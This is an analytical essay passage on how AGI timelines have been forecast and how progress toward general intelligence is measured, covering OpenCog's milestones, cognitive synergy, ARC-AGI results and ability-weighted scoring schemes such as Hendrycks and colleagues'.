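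Some evidence suggests the panel is too cautious. The institute also asked about the 80% time horizon, which is the length of software task an AI system completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The best system had a time horizon of 1.5 hours when the survey began, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

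### Too early and too late

Todd, who writes about AI and had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, compared forecasts with about 18 months of results. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Developments they predicted in six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

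His examples look very different from the early predictions:

| Forecast | Predicted date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess champion (Simon and Newell, 1957) | By 1967 | 1997 |
| Machines that can do any human work (Simon, 1965) | By 1985 | Not achieved by 1985 |
| Human-level AGI (OpenCog, 2011) | 2019–2021 | Not achieved by 2021 |
| A famous unsolved maths problem (AI researchers, 2024) | About 2054 | 2026 |
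| 97% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics (Todd, 2025) | 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| $90 billion in annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | End of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was no better than the surveyed researchers at predicting mathematical discoveries. He had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a problem like the Millennium Prize problems by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known solutions and having new insights.

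He gives two main reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would continue, so he often chose a number halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. That was a sensible hedge, but progress stayed on the fast trend. He also misread low benchmark scores. A rise from 2% to 4%, though it looks trivial, is about as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20% on the curve that benchmark scores usually follow.

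Todd notes that most of the cautious forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. The scoring also covers a short period, and Todd chose the questions himself. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a milder result for a different group, whose median forecasts were close on most of the benchmarks related to AI research.

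Averaging the founders' forecasts, which were decades too early, with the panels' forecasts, which were too late, would be a mistake because they were about different things. OpenCog's developers were too optimistic about their own design, while the surveys and superforecasters were too pessimistic about the whole field. A funder should therefore probably move the surveys' dates for the field somewhat earlier, but trust a founder's date for his own project no more than before.

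Even the company leaders' mild optimism would matter over a longer period. If they expect something to take six months and it takes eighteen, they have underestimated the time by a factor of three. A founder who made the same proportional error in a ten-year forecast would be off by twenty years.

### From next year's scores to the date of AGI

Short-range questions recur and can be checked quickly, unlike forecasts of when AGI will arrive, so it's natural to trust people who answer them well. Half of the forecasters in the Epoch AI study expected HLMI by 2030, 17 years before the 50% date in the 2023 survey, and they predicted the results of several 2025 benchmarks well. Is that success evidence for the 2030 date?

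Accurate predictions for 2025 support a forecaster's date for AGI only if people with later dates would have made worse ones. Suppose two forecasters agree on every benchmark score for the next two years. One thinks AGI will follow once the scores are high enough. The other thinks it also requires a machine that can learn a job over months, which the benchmarks don't measure, and expects that to take another twenty years. They will have identical records in 2028, so those records won't be evidence for one date over the other.

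A record of short-range forecasts is more useful as evidence against views that make definite predictions about the near future. Someone who thought in 2024 that language models had nearly stopped improving would have done badly in Todd's scoring, and should have less influence on anyone's estimate of when AGI will arrive. Several good scores are weaker evidence than they look, because forecasts of mathematics, programming and revenue all depend partly on how fast AI is improving. A person who guessed that pace correctly would have been right about all of them.

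A tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 provides some direct evidence on the value of expert forecasts. Superforecasters gave AI about a 2% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it about 9%. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind achieved one in July 2025. But the institute found little connection between participants' accuracy on short-range questions and their long-range estimates of existential risk. Risk and timing are different questions, but this finding is still a reason not to assume that good short-range forecasters share a view of the long-range future.

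Forecasters with a good record can also change their dates. Todd ranks *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, among the most accurate forecasts, since events have moved 70–90% as fast as it described. Some of the same people wrote *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), about when a company would rather keep its AI researchers than its human ones. Until recently, the most bullish of them gave this a 50% chance before 2029. In November 2026, all of them thought it would probably happen in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down.

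The forecasters changed their date mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. They were right to respond to new evidence, but METR wouldn't have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, so the new date is less certain than it sounds.

Others revised their dates that month too. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, collected several people's new forecasts and many sceptics' objections, and wrote that many of the revisions were responses to METR's report. Sarma and colleagues argue that when different forecasting methods all move in the same direction, the signal is stronger. That is true if the methods are independent, but if ten people change their minds after reading the same report, their agreement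 adds little evidence beyond the report itself.

Short-range results are much more informative about a single team's plan, because the plan's later stages depend on its earlier ones. OpenCog was already well behind schedule by the end of 2013, so a funder could doubt its date for AGI without waiting until 2021 or having an opinion about when the rest of the field would build AGI.

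## Why partial progress is hard to measure

A missed milestone is evidence against a plan only if the milestone measures progress towards AGI. In June 2011, three months after OpenCog put dates on its two-year plan, Goertzel and his colleague Jared Wigmore suggested that such milestones might be impossible to find.

Goertzel wrote in *AGI Intelligence Testing* (2008) that it was not so hard to tell when someone had achieved human-level AGI, but that judging incremental progress was "a much subtler matter". He proposed a set of preschool tests for systems that control a robot or a virtual body.

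*Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?* (Goertzel and Wigmore, 2011) listed some plausible tests for human-level AGI, such as a robot passing university under the same rules as any other student. Nobody had a comparable test for a system a quarter or half of the way there. Candidates included making coffee in a stranger's house, answering questions about a story and learning an unfamiliar video game. For each one, some researchers thought only a system well on its way to AGI could pass, while others thought a narrow program could be designed to pass it. The only way to find out was for many people to spend a long time trying hard to build such a program.

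### Tricky cognitive synergy

Goertzel and Wigmore's explanation begins with cognitive synergy, the cooperation between components that CogPrime relies on. If human-level AGI needs ten components, a system with eight would be badly impaired, and one with six or seven might hardly be able to do anything. They compare such a partial system to two-thirds of a human brain, which may not be much use either.

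Even with synergy, a system with six of the ten components might be better at something than anything else available, and that would be measurable progress. They therefore add a stronger assumption, that for any given task someone can build a much simpler system that does better than those six components. They find this plausible because a component that has to cooperate with nine others is probably harder to build than one with a single job, an impression they also got from their own work on OpenCog. They call the combined hypothesis "tricky cognitive synergy", where "tricky" means that a small change in how a system is put together can make a large difference to what it does.

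If the hypothesis is true, an incomplete AGI will lose to some narrow system on every test. Goertzel and Wigmore concluded that AGI developers shouldn't worry much about producing compelling interim results, and that a lack of them "may not imply one is on a wrong development path". They admitted they hadn't proved anything, and said they would love a rigorous test that could convince sceptics and funders.

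A simple formula shows how this could work. The formula and its numbers are illustrative and don't come from Goertzel and Wigmore. Suppose that a system with k of its ten components in place has this score on a test:

score = (k/10)^8

| Components in place | Score | Tasks solved out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.4% | 4 |
| 6 | 1.7% | 17 |
| 7 | 5.8% | 58 |
| 8 | 17% | 168 |
| 9 | 43% | 430 |
| 10 | 100% | 1,000 |

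If the best narrow system scores 30%, it stays ahead until the team adds the ninth component. At one component a year, the team would trail a much simpler system for eight years and overtake it in the ninth.

But the team's score rises at every step. A test with twenty tasks would probably miss the early gains, while a test with a thousand would show them clearly. The team could also compare each version of its system with the previous one instead of with the narrow system. Even if Goertzel and Wigmore are right that partial results won't impress anyone, the results may still be measurable.

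### What a funder could conclude

Someone who visits the project once, when its score is 0.4%, can't distinguish it from a project whose design is wrong. Suppose she has a 98% chance of seeing nothing impressive if the design is right, and a 99% chance if it is wrong. The likelihood ratio is 0.99, so her estimate that the design is right stays close to her prior, which was probably very low for a small team promising AGI within a decade. The team can fairly say that her visit proved nothing against it, but it can't cite the visit as support.

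Teams with wrong designs could make the same excuse. A funder who accepted it from all of them would have to fund every project to the end to find out which, if any, worked. That would be expensive if each project needed the $80 million Goertzel requested in 2013.

Tricky cognitive synergy implies that an incomplete system can't easily produce impressive partial results, which is hard to reconcile with OpenCog's own plans. The roadmap scheduled toddler-level intelligence for the end of 2012, and under the 2013 proposal the system would pass a child's intelligence test in its third year. Either would have been an impressive partial result.

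A team that believes the hypothesis could do better by publishing the curve it expects its scores to follow. Suppose it predicts that its next three components will raise its score from 4 tasks in 1,000 to about 17, 58 and 168, and the results match. The funder would then have good evidence for the design, even though a narrow system would still solve 300, because a team that misunderstood its own system would be unlikely to predict those scores. Goertzel and Wigmore gave no curve, so almost any low score is compatible with their argument.

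Goertzel later tried to define synergy more precisely in *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017). There, two processes have synergy if they can help each other when they get stuck. He expresses this as an inequality between the resources that different routes to a result require. Developers could, in principle, check this inequality in their own system without comparing its test scores with those of other systems. But he presents the model only as a step that he hopes will lead to theorems about synergy and general intelligence. A sceptic could accept that a system has plenty of synergy and still doubt that it is close to AGI.

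### Tests that readers proposed

Several readers of the 2011 post thought good tests already existed. Josh Jordan suggested the Hutter Prize, which the AI researcher Marcus Hutter pays to people who compress a fixed sample of Wikipedia into less space than the previous record. To compress text, a program has to find regularities in it. The Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* states that the aim is to encourage intelligent compressors "as a path to AGI". Entrants have to count the size of their decompression program as well as that of the compressed file, so they can't win by hiding the text in the program.

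Goertzel replied that people could make small gains by adjusting existing compressors, which wouldn't bring AGI any closer. He said a human-like mind connected to a compressor would do very well, but he couldn't see how the contest would measure progress between these two extremes.

The results since then support him. Between July 2019 and September 2024, the record for compressing a one-gigabyte sample fell about 5%, from 116.7 million bytes to 110.8 million. Language models improved greatly over those years, so the prize was a poor measure of progress in AI.

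The essay *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* blames the rules, which allow entrants roughly one processor core and less than ten gigabytes of memory. The rules also count the program's size toward the total, which rules out large models. If making a model one terabyte larger saves 0.01 bits on each byte of text, the total shrinks only after about 800 terabytes of text, and the sample is one gigabyte. Yet a program that predicts text well can also compress it well, and developers train language models to predict text. So the quantity Jordan chose did improve as AI became more capable, but the contest excluded the systems that were improving it.

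The essay proposes testing entrants on future changes to Wikipedia, which nobody can memorise in advance. Fraser (2026) says in *The Hutter Prize* that recent entries are probably tuned to the peculiarities of one fixed file, and the proposed test would help with this problem too. Fraser also questions whether a system that compresses better is more intelligent.

Russell Wallace, another participant in the 2011 discussion, argued that no single test could be enough, since a general intelligence has to do well at many things. He wanted a compound test, and Tim Tyler suggested having a machine generate the tasks. Goertzel objected that the ranking would depend on how much weight each task received, and that a collection of specialised programs could get a higher average than an unfinished AGI. He added that intelligence tests work for humans because people who are good at verbal analogies tend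 to be good at other things. The programs that solved analogies reasonably well had no other useful abilities.

That was a reasonable description of AI in 2011, but language models are different. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a study by Ilić and Gignac in which a single general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in models' test results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90%, though for only 19 models. The usual figure for people is 40–60%.

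These figures don't mean that language models have more general intelligence than people. Newer and larger models tend to be better at everything, so a sample of weak and strong models will show high correlations. If no model can remember what happened last week, memory doesn't contribute to the differences between models, so the general factor won't reveal that they all lack it. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats the high correlations partly as a fault of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

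Richard Loosemore would be interested in a robot that could make coffee in a stranger's kitchen only if the same system had learned its way up to that skill. Goertzel pointed out that a developer could fake this learning by programming the finished skill and revealing it gradually. An evaluator could make faking harder by choosing the lessons. Goertzel suggested a similar test, in which evaluators would give each system a wide range of tasks that its developers hadn't seen and watch it learn them. He thought this was promising but would be complicated.

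He predicted that on such a test most AGI programs would do very poorly until they were nearly complete, then make a large jump, and then improve steadily. Critics can check this prediction. He also agreed with a commenter that developers who trust a particular approach can measure progress within it. It is harder to find a measure that will persuade people who don't share their confidence in the design, including most funders.

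### Milestones from preschool to coffee

The following year, Goertzel and eleven other researchers nevertheless published a set of milestones. Adams and colleagues describe these scenarios:

| Scenario | What the system has to do |
|---|---|
| Video games | Learn many different games, including ones its developers haven't seen, from the picture, sound and score |
| Preschool | Build, play and talk in ways that resemble a young child's thinking |
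| Reading | Work through the school reading curriculum, including picture books, and pass the usual assessments |
| Stories and scenes | Describe a film in words, or retell a story as a film |
| School | Join a real high-school class through a character on a screen, and keep up with the work |
| Wozniak test | Enter an unfamiliar home, find the kitchen and make coffee to the householder's taste |

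The authors count seven scenarios, presumably because the preschool has a robot version and a virtual one. They also list 14 broad areas of ability, such as memory, planning and social interaction, and suggest a rough scale for progress. If a system did well on tasks covering a quarter of these areas, in several of the scenarios, its developers could claim interesting progress. At half, they could claim very substantial progress, and at 90% they could say they were almost there.

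This scale doesn't fit well with the argument Goertzel made a year earlier. In the worked example, a system with half its components solves only 0.4% of the tasks, so it wouldn't do well in half the areas. The two could be consistent if a project passed the 25% and 50% marks in quick succession near the end, but then the marks would be little help in judging the project in its third year.

The authors recognized the risk that someone might write a separate program for each task, plus a simple one to choose between them, which they call the "big switch statement" approach. To make this harder, they recommend broad families of tasks in settings that developers don't know in advance, such as an arbitrary preschool or textbook. They also include many tasks that require learning, so even a system built this way would need programs that could learn a good deal.

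In the school scenario, if the system can't yet see or understand speech, hidden human helpers can do so and pass on the results as symbols. A team with eight of ten components could use the same method to test them as though the other two were in place. This would work for an ability like vision, which a person can supply from outside, but probably not for one like the allocation of attention, which has to interact with everything else inside the system.

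Adams and colleagues thought even Pong might be too hard as a starting point for the video-game scenario. Less than two years later, Pong was one of the seven Atari games that DeepMind's program learned. DeepMind's researchers chose the games themselves, so this was an easier test than the one in the scenario, but the partial success was easy to measure.

### Success that leads nowhere

Goertzel and Wigmore worried that poor results could hide real progress. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who began criticising AI in the 1960s, worried instead that people could mistake good results for progress towards AI.

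Machine translation was one of his examples. In 1954 a researcher produced the first mechanical dictionary, and many people in the field felt that a working translation system was close. Over the next ten years, five US government agencies spent about $16 million on the research without getting one. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel observed that researchers had solved many problems, but only the simplest, and that the few remaining were very hard.

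The "first-step fallacy", a term Dreyfus took from Bar-Hillel, is the belief that a field has been "inching along a continuum" towards AI since it began, and that even trivial improvements count as progress (Dreyfus, quoted in Mitchell, 2021, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*). Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

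A monkey that climbs a tree gets a few metres closer to the moon, but it can climb no further once it reaches the top. When a team reports an early success, a critic should therefore ask how much further the same method can go, as well as how much it has already achieved.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, argues that when a machine performs amazingly at a narrow task, people often assume the whole field is that much closer to general AI. She cites Deep Blue, Watson and GPT-3 as systems that people described as steps toward it. Like Dreyfus, she thinks the unexpected obstacle has been common sense. She adds that high scores can be misleading because a neural network may find statistical shortcuts that produce correct answers for the wrong reasons. Researchers also tend to name benchmarks after the abilities they hope to test, so a program that does well on a "reading comprehension"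 benchmark can lead to headlines saying that computers read better than people, even though the test is very limited.

A founder may be tempted to use whichever argument suits him, explaining his own poor results by synergy and dismissing a rival's good results as a first-step fallacy. Both explanations could be correct, but he would need evidence other than the scores, because he would have judged each project the same way whatever it scored.

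### What large neural networks suggest

Language models have not followed the pattern that Goertzel predicted for AGI programs. They became useful while still obviously incomplete, and they kept improving over several generations. GPT-5, for example, was very good at mathematics although it couldn't store long-term memories. Language models also replaced many narrow systems, such as programs built only to translate or summarise text. At least one kind of broad system can therefore lack a major ability and still outperform narrow ones.

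This is strong evidence against tricky cognitive synergy as a general rule about AI. The hypothesis could still be true of designs like CogPrime, whose developers build the components separately and then connect them. But if such designs show little progress until they are almost finished, funders have good reason to prefer a design that improves visibly along the way.

Goertzel could reply that language models are unusually broad examples of narrow AI rather than incomplete AGIs, but he would then be relying more on Mitchell's argument than on his own.

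Combinations of skills do sometimes appear suddenly in neural networks. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), a study of image-generating networks, uses a simple model to explain why. If a network has a probability p of learning each simple ability at every step of training, and a task needs n of these abilities, the chance that the network can do the task after t steps is:

P(n) = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

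Suppose a task needs eight abilities, and a network has a 10% chance of learning each one at every step (the numbers are illustrative). After 10 steps, the network has a 65% chance of having learned any one ability, but only a 3% chance of being able to do the whole task. After 30 steps, the chances are 96% and 71%. Tests of the whole task would show almost no progress at first and then a rapid rise, even though separate tests of the eight abilities would show progress from the beginning.

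Experiments on language models suggest that this kind of testing can work. In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked nine models' performance on 53 simple tasks and 38 combinations of them during training. One simple task was to turn "run" into "running", and a combined version also required capital letters. The models mostly learned the combinations after their parts, and different models learned the tasks in a similar order (the average rank correlation was 0.81, where 1 means an identical order). The researchers could predict fairly well how a model's performance on a combined task would develop, without testing it on that task, by comparing how the model represents different tasks internally. But the models were small and the tasks were very easy for people. Even so, performance on combinations that included spelling something backwards usually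 stayed at zero throughout training.

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) derives a rule for how performance improves with scale. If a model does reasonably well on single skills, a model ten times larger should do about as well on pairs of skills, and one a hundred times larger should do so on groups of four. Groups of eight would take a thousandfold increase or less, because the theory gives a minimum for the improvement. Goertzel and Wigmore's argument lacked a rule of this kind. However, nobody has a complete list of the skills that AGI requires, so the rule can't be used to calculate how far away AGI is.

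Measured progress also depends on the scoring rule. Some researchers argue that sudden jumps in performance are an effect of all-or-nothing scoring and disappear when evaluators give partial credit. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) objects that a smooth score is easy to invent, but is unlikely to measure progress towards learning a task if it ignores the task's structure. For example, a program that gets seven of the eight digits of a product right may have nearly learned to multiply, or it may just be good at guessing digits.

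GPT-3 now looks like a poor example of the first-step fallacy. The forum post *Review of “Why AI is Harder Than We Think”* accepted that the fallacy was real but argued that GPT-3 was already somewhat general. Its author supposed that GPT-3 might have 1% of general intelligence and a chess program 0.001%, which on a logarithmic scale would put GPT-3 closer to full general intelligence than to the chess program. The percentages are made up, but GPT-3, unlike Deep Blue, could attempt many tasks that nobody had designed it for. Companies have since built much more general systems by extending the same basic method, so GPT-3 was at least a step towards those.

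Machine translation now works well because developers trained neural networks on enormous amounts of text. The mechanical dictionaries of the 1950s contributed very little. Bar-Hillel was right that the early success was a bad reason to expect more from the same method, but it would have been a mistake to conclude that no method would work.

Tricky cognitive synergy may still matter for whatever current models lack. Hendrycks and colleagues add up the scores for their ten abilities, so GPT-5's zero for storing memories lowered its score by only a tenth of the possible total. Multiplying the scores would have given a total of zero. Adding makes sense for work that uses one ability at a time, since a model can solve an equation without remembering earlier conversations. Multiplying may be more accurate for a job that lasts six months, because a worker who forgets every conversation will probably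 fail at it however good she is at mathematics.

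## Tests that try to measure general intelligence

Adding or multiplying scores makes sense only if each score measures the ability it is meant to. IQ tests can easily fail to do this when machines take them. In 2003 Pritika Sanghi and David Dowe wrote some simple programs to take ordinary IQ tests, and *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) reports that the programs scored about as well as people. A high score is a sign of wider ability in a person but not in a program, as Goertzel pointed out about verbal analogies.

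IQ tests therefore have some construct validity for people but none for these programs. Designers of AGI tests have the added problem that they disagree about what general intelligence is. Four of their proposals measure it in quite different ways, so a rise from 30% to 60% means something different on each.

### Reward in every possible environment

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter, who funds the compression prize, wanted a definition that would fit any agent, human or not. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they imagine an agent that acts in an environment, observes what happens and receives rewards. A maze, a chess game and a stock market are all environments in this sense. The agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward in every computable environment, added up with more weight on the simpler ones:

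Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment with a 20-bit program gets 1/1,024 the weight of one with a 10-bit program.

Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses their broad range of environments but rejects this appeal to simplicity. Weights that shrink in some way are hard to avoid, though, because a sum over infinitely many environments could otherwise be infinite.

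*Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) explains that the result can't be calculated exactly because it depends on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program for an environment. To be sure that a program is the shortest, you would have to find out what every shorter program does. Some of those never stop running, and no general method can identify all of them in advance.

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes a test that scores an agent on a sample of environments. A computer generates random programs in a very simple language, and each program serves as an environment. Short programs come up more often than long ones, so they count more toward the score. The agent interacts with each program for a fixed number of steps, and the computer cuts off programs that take too long. The agent's score is its average reward.

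The test ranked several learning programs in a sensible order. However, the scores depend on the programming language used to write the environments, since an environment that is simple in one language may be complicated in another. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that an odd enough language can give any computable agent a universal intelligence close to the maximum.

Suppose an agent's score rises from 0.3 to 0.6 when environments are described in a reasonable programming language. It now earns much more reward without being told the environments' rules, which is a real gain in generality. But a few very simple environments can carry a large share of the weight, so the agent might have gained most of its points by learning to repeat whichever action is rewarded. If the shortest program for a world with kitchens and colleagues were 1,000 bits long, which is surely too low, that world's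 weight would be about 1 in 10^301, and an agent could fail completely there without any detectable effect on its score.

### How quickly a system learns

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in 2019 that skill is the wrong thing to measure. With enough built-in knowledge or practice data, developers can produce high skill at almost any single task, as IBM did at chess. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Roughly, for each task:

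intelligence ≈ difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a person or machine learns new skills. If two students get the same mark in a French exam, one after three months of lessons and the other after ten years in Paris, they are equally skilled, but the first has shown more intelligence. His full formula can't be calculated exactly because it uses Kolmogorov complexity to measure difficulty.

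Chollet also published a practical test, now called ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, with a rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as "turn the largest shape red". The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only "core knowledge", such as an understanding of objects and counting, so that knowing more facts gives no advantage.

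The first version of the ARC test remained unsolved for about five years. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes a 2024 contest that offered $600,000 for a score above 85%. More than 1,430 teams entered, and the best scored 55.5%. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with about 170 times as much compute.

The puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, which appeared in 2025, combine several rules. That year's winning contest entry scored 24% at $0.20 a puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The next year's winner scored 91.25%, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

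The third version replaces the puzzles with games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that a player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a list of legal actions, but no rules or stated goal. The score compares the number of actions the player takes on each level with a human baseline, so a player who finishes by trying everything loses credit. To score 100%, a system must complete every level of every game in no more actions than the human baseline.

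When the test came out in March 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that people could solve every game and that leading AI systems scored below 1%. That spring, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In July, the best verified score on games that developers hadn't seen was still only 7.78%.

| Version | What the solver does | Early best score | Later best score |
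|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Infers a rule from a few grids | 55.5% (2024 contest) | 87.5% (o3, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | Infers several rules at once | 24% (2025 contest) | 91.25% (2026 contest) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Learns games without instructions | 0.51% (March 2026) | 81.2% or 100%, depending on the set-up (December 2026) |

The two December scores come from different models in different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, has a standard harness in which a model carries forward only the notes it writes. Its other harness, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% with the standard harness. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with the adapter.

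ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra, at maximum reasoning effort, scored 62.7% with the standard harness at a cost of $26,098, and 98.6% with the adapter for $17,332. OpenAI had noticed the same effect in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its earlier reasoning.

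A rise from 30% to 60% on ARC-AGI-3 could therefore mean that a model has become better at learning games, or that someone has let it keep its earlier reasoning between moves. ARC Prize defends the standard harness because it treats every company's model alike, and thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed with it. The standard harness is reasonable for ranking models, but the adapter seems closer to the conditions for the human players, who didn't have to write down everything they wanted to remember between moves.

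With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games, so this result is strong evidence against the view that language models can't learn anything unfamiliar.

It is less clear how intelligent GPT-6 Astra is by Chollet's own definition. His formula accounts for all of a system's prior knowledge and experience, but the test counts only its actions in the game. The model had already trained on far more text and code than anyone could read in a lifetime. People bring years of experience too. Restricting the test to core knowledge makes the comparison fairer, but doesn't offset a model's practice at solving puzzles.

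People also cost much less. ARC Prize paid them roughly $17.78 for each game they completed. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817, enough to pay people for about 1,060 completed games, and the whole benchmark was to have only about 150 games.

A rise from 30% to 60% on ARC-AGI-2 shows that a system can work out unfamiliar rules more often, but a system evidently doesn't need broad abilities to score in the thirties. Faisal mentions a network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. GPT-3 had more than 2,000 times as many parameters.

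### Ten abilities with equal weight

Hendrycks and colleagues base their definition on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which human test scores rise and fall together. One version of the theory lists 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six physical or sensory ones and form their ten from the rest. Each is worth 10 points:

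| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Points still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 4 |
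| Speed | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **43** |

The overall score rose from 27% to 57%, a large improvement. Mathematics, reasoning and hearing accounted for 19 of the 30 points gained. Memory storage, memory retrieval and speed contributed none, and they account for 23 of the 43 points still missing.

OpenAI released the two models about 29 months apart, and a straight line through their scores reaches 100% in early 2029. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics and reading, however, so scores could keep rising at that rate only if other abilities improved faster, including some that hadn't improved at all.

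Published scores for newer models are hard to find. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, published in November 2026, still uses scores from 2025. Those scores are too old to show how capable AI is now, especially because developers have put a lot of work into memory.

Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to prioritize breadth. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same psychological theory but gives half of its generality score to sensing and movement. The next table applies different weights to the results above. The fourth row uses that split and assumes, for illustration, that both models would score zero for sensing and movement.

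| Weighting | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal weights | 27% | 57% |
| Knowledge, reading and mathematics only | 60% | 97% |
| Half the weight on storing memories | 15% | 32% |
| Half the weight on sensing and movement | 14% | 29% |
| The lowest of the ten scores | 0% | 0% |

All five rows use the same test results, but depending on the row, GPT-5 could be almost at general intelligence, about halfway there or nowhere near it. The second row may be the most relevant for a company that wants help with written reports, while the third is probably better for one that wants to replace an employee.

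Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, also criticises equal weights for letting a system with no long-term memory score well. He adds that current models often hide this lack of memory by rereading long records or searching an external store. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also objects to a simple average and proposes a measure that penalises uneven scores across abilities.

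Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated much of this. They warn that a system with a high total score but no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the ten individual scores alongside the total. Those ten scores are a better guide than the total to how close a system is to AGI.

### Comparing machines with a sample of people

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework that Legg helped to write nineteen years after his paper with Hutter, gives no total score. It lists ten faculties, of which eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning and resisting distraction). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the basic faculties at once.

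The framework covers only what a system can do, not how it does it. A language model and a design like CogPrime could therefore take the same tests, which would help a funder choose between them.

The human sample should be representative of adults who have finished secondary school. Participants would do the same tasks as the AI system, with the same instructions and tools. For each faculty, evaluators would then calculate the percentage of participants the system outperforms.

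On this scale, a rise from 30% to 60% in reasoning means a system used to beat three people in ten and now beats six. If the scores follow a bell curve, this is a fairly small step, about 12 points on an IQ scale. Going from the 98th percentile to the 99.9th is a larger step, about 16 points. Percentiles also don't show progress outside the human range. A system could become ten times better at a task and stay at zero because it still does worse than everyone in the sample.

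*Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) reports that AI models given tests with human norms scored at or above the 98th percentile for verbal comprehension and working memory, but below the 1st for perceptual reasoning. With so many scores at the very top or bottom, the tests were of little use for tracking improvement, so the researchers made versions that become much harder than any person could manage.

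The working-memory result seems inconsistent with the 4 out of 10 that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5. The models may have differed, and the tests certainly did. Hendrycks and colleagues include memory for images and sounds, while a classic test might ask someone to repeat a list of digits, which is easy for a model that has the list in its input. Both are called tests of working memory, but at least one has poor construct validity as a general measure of it in machines.

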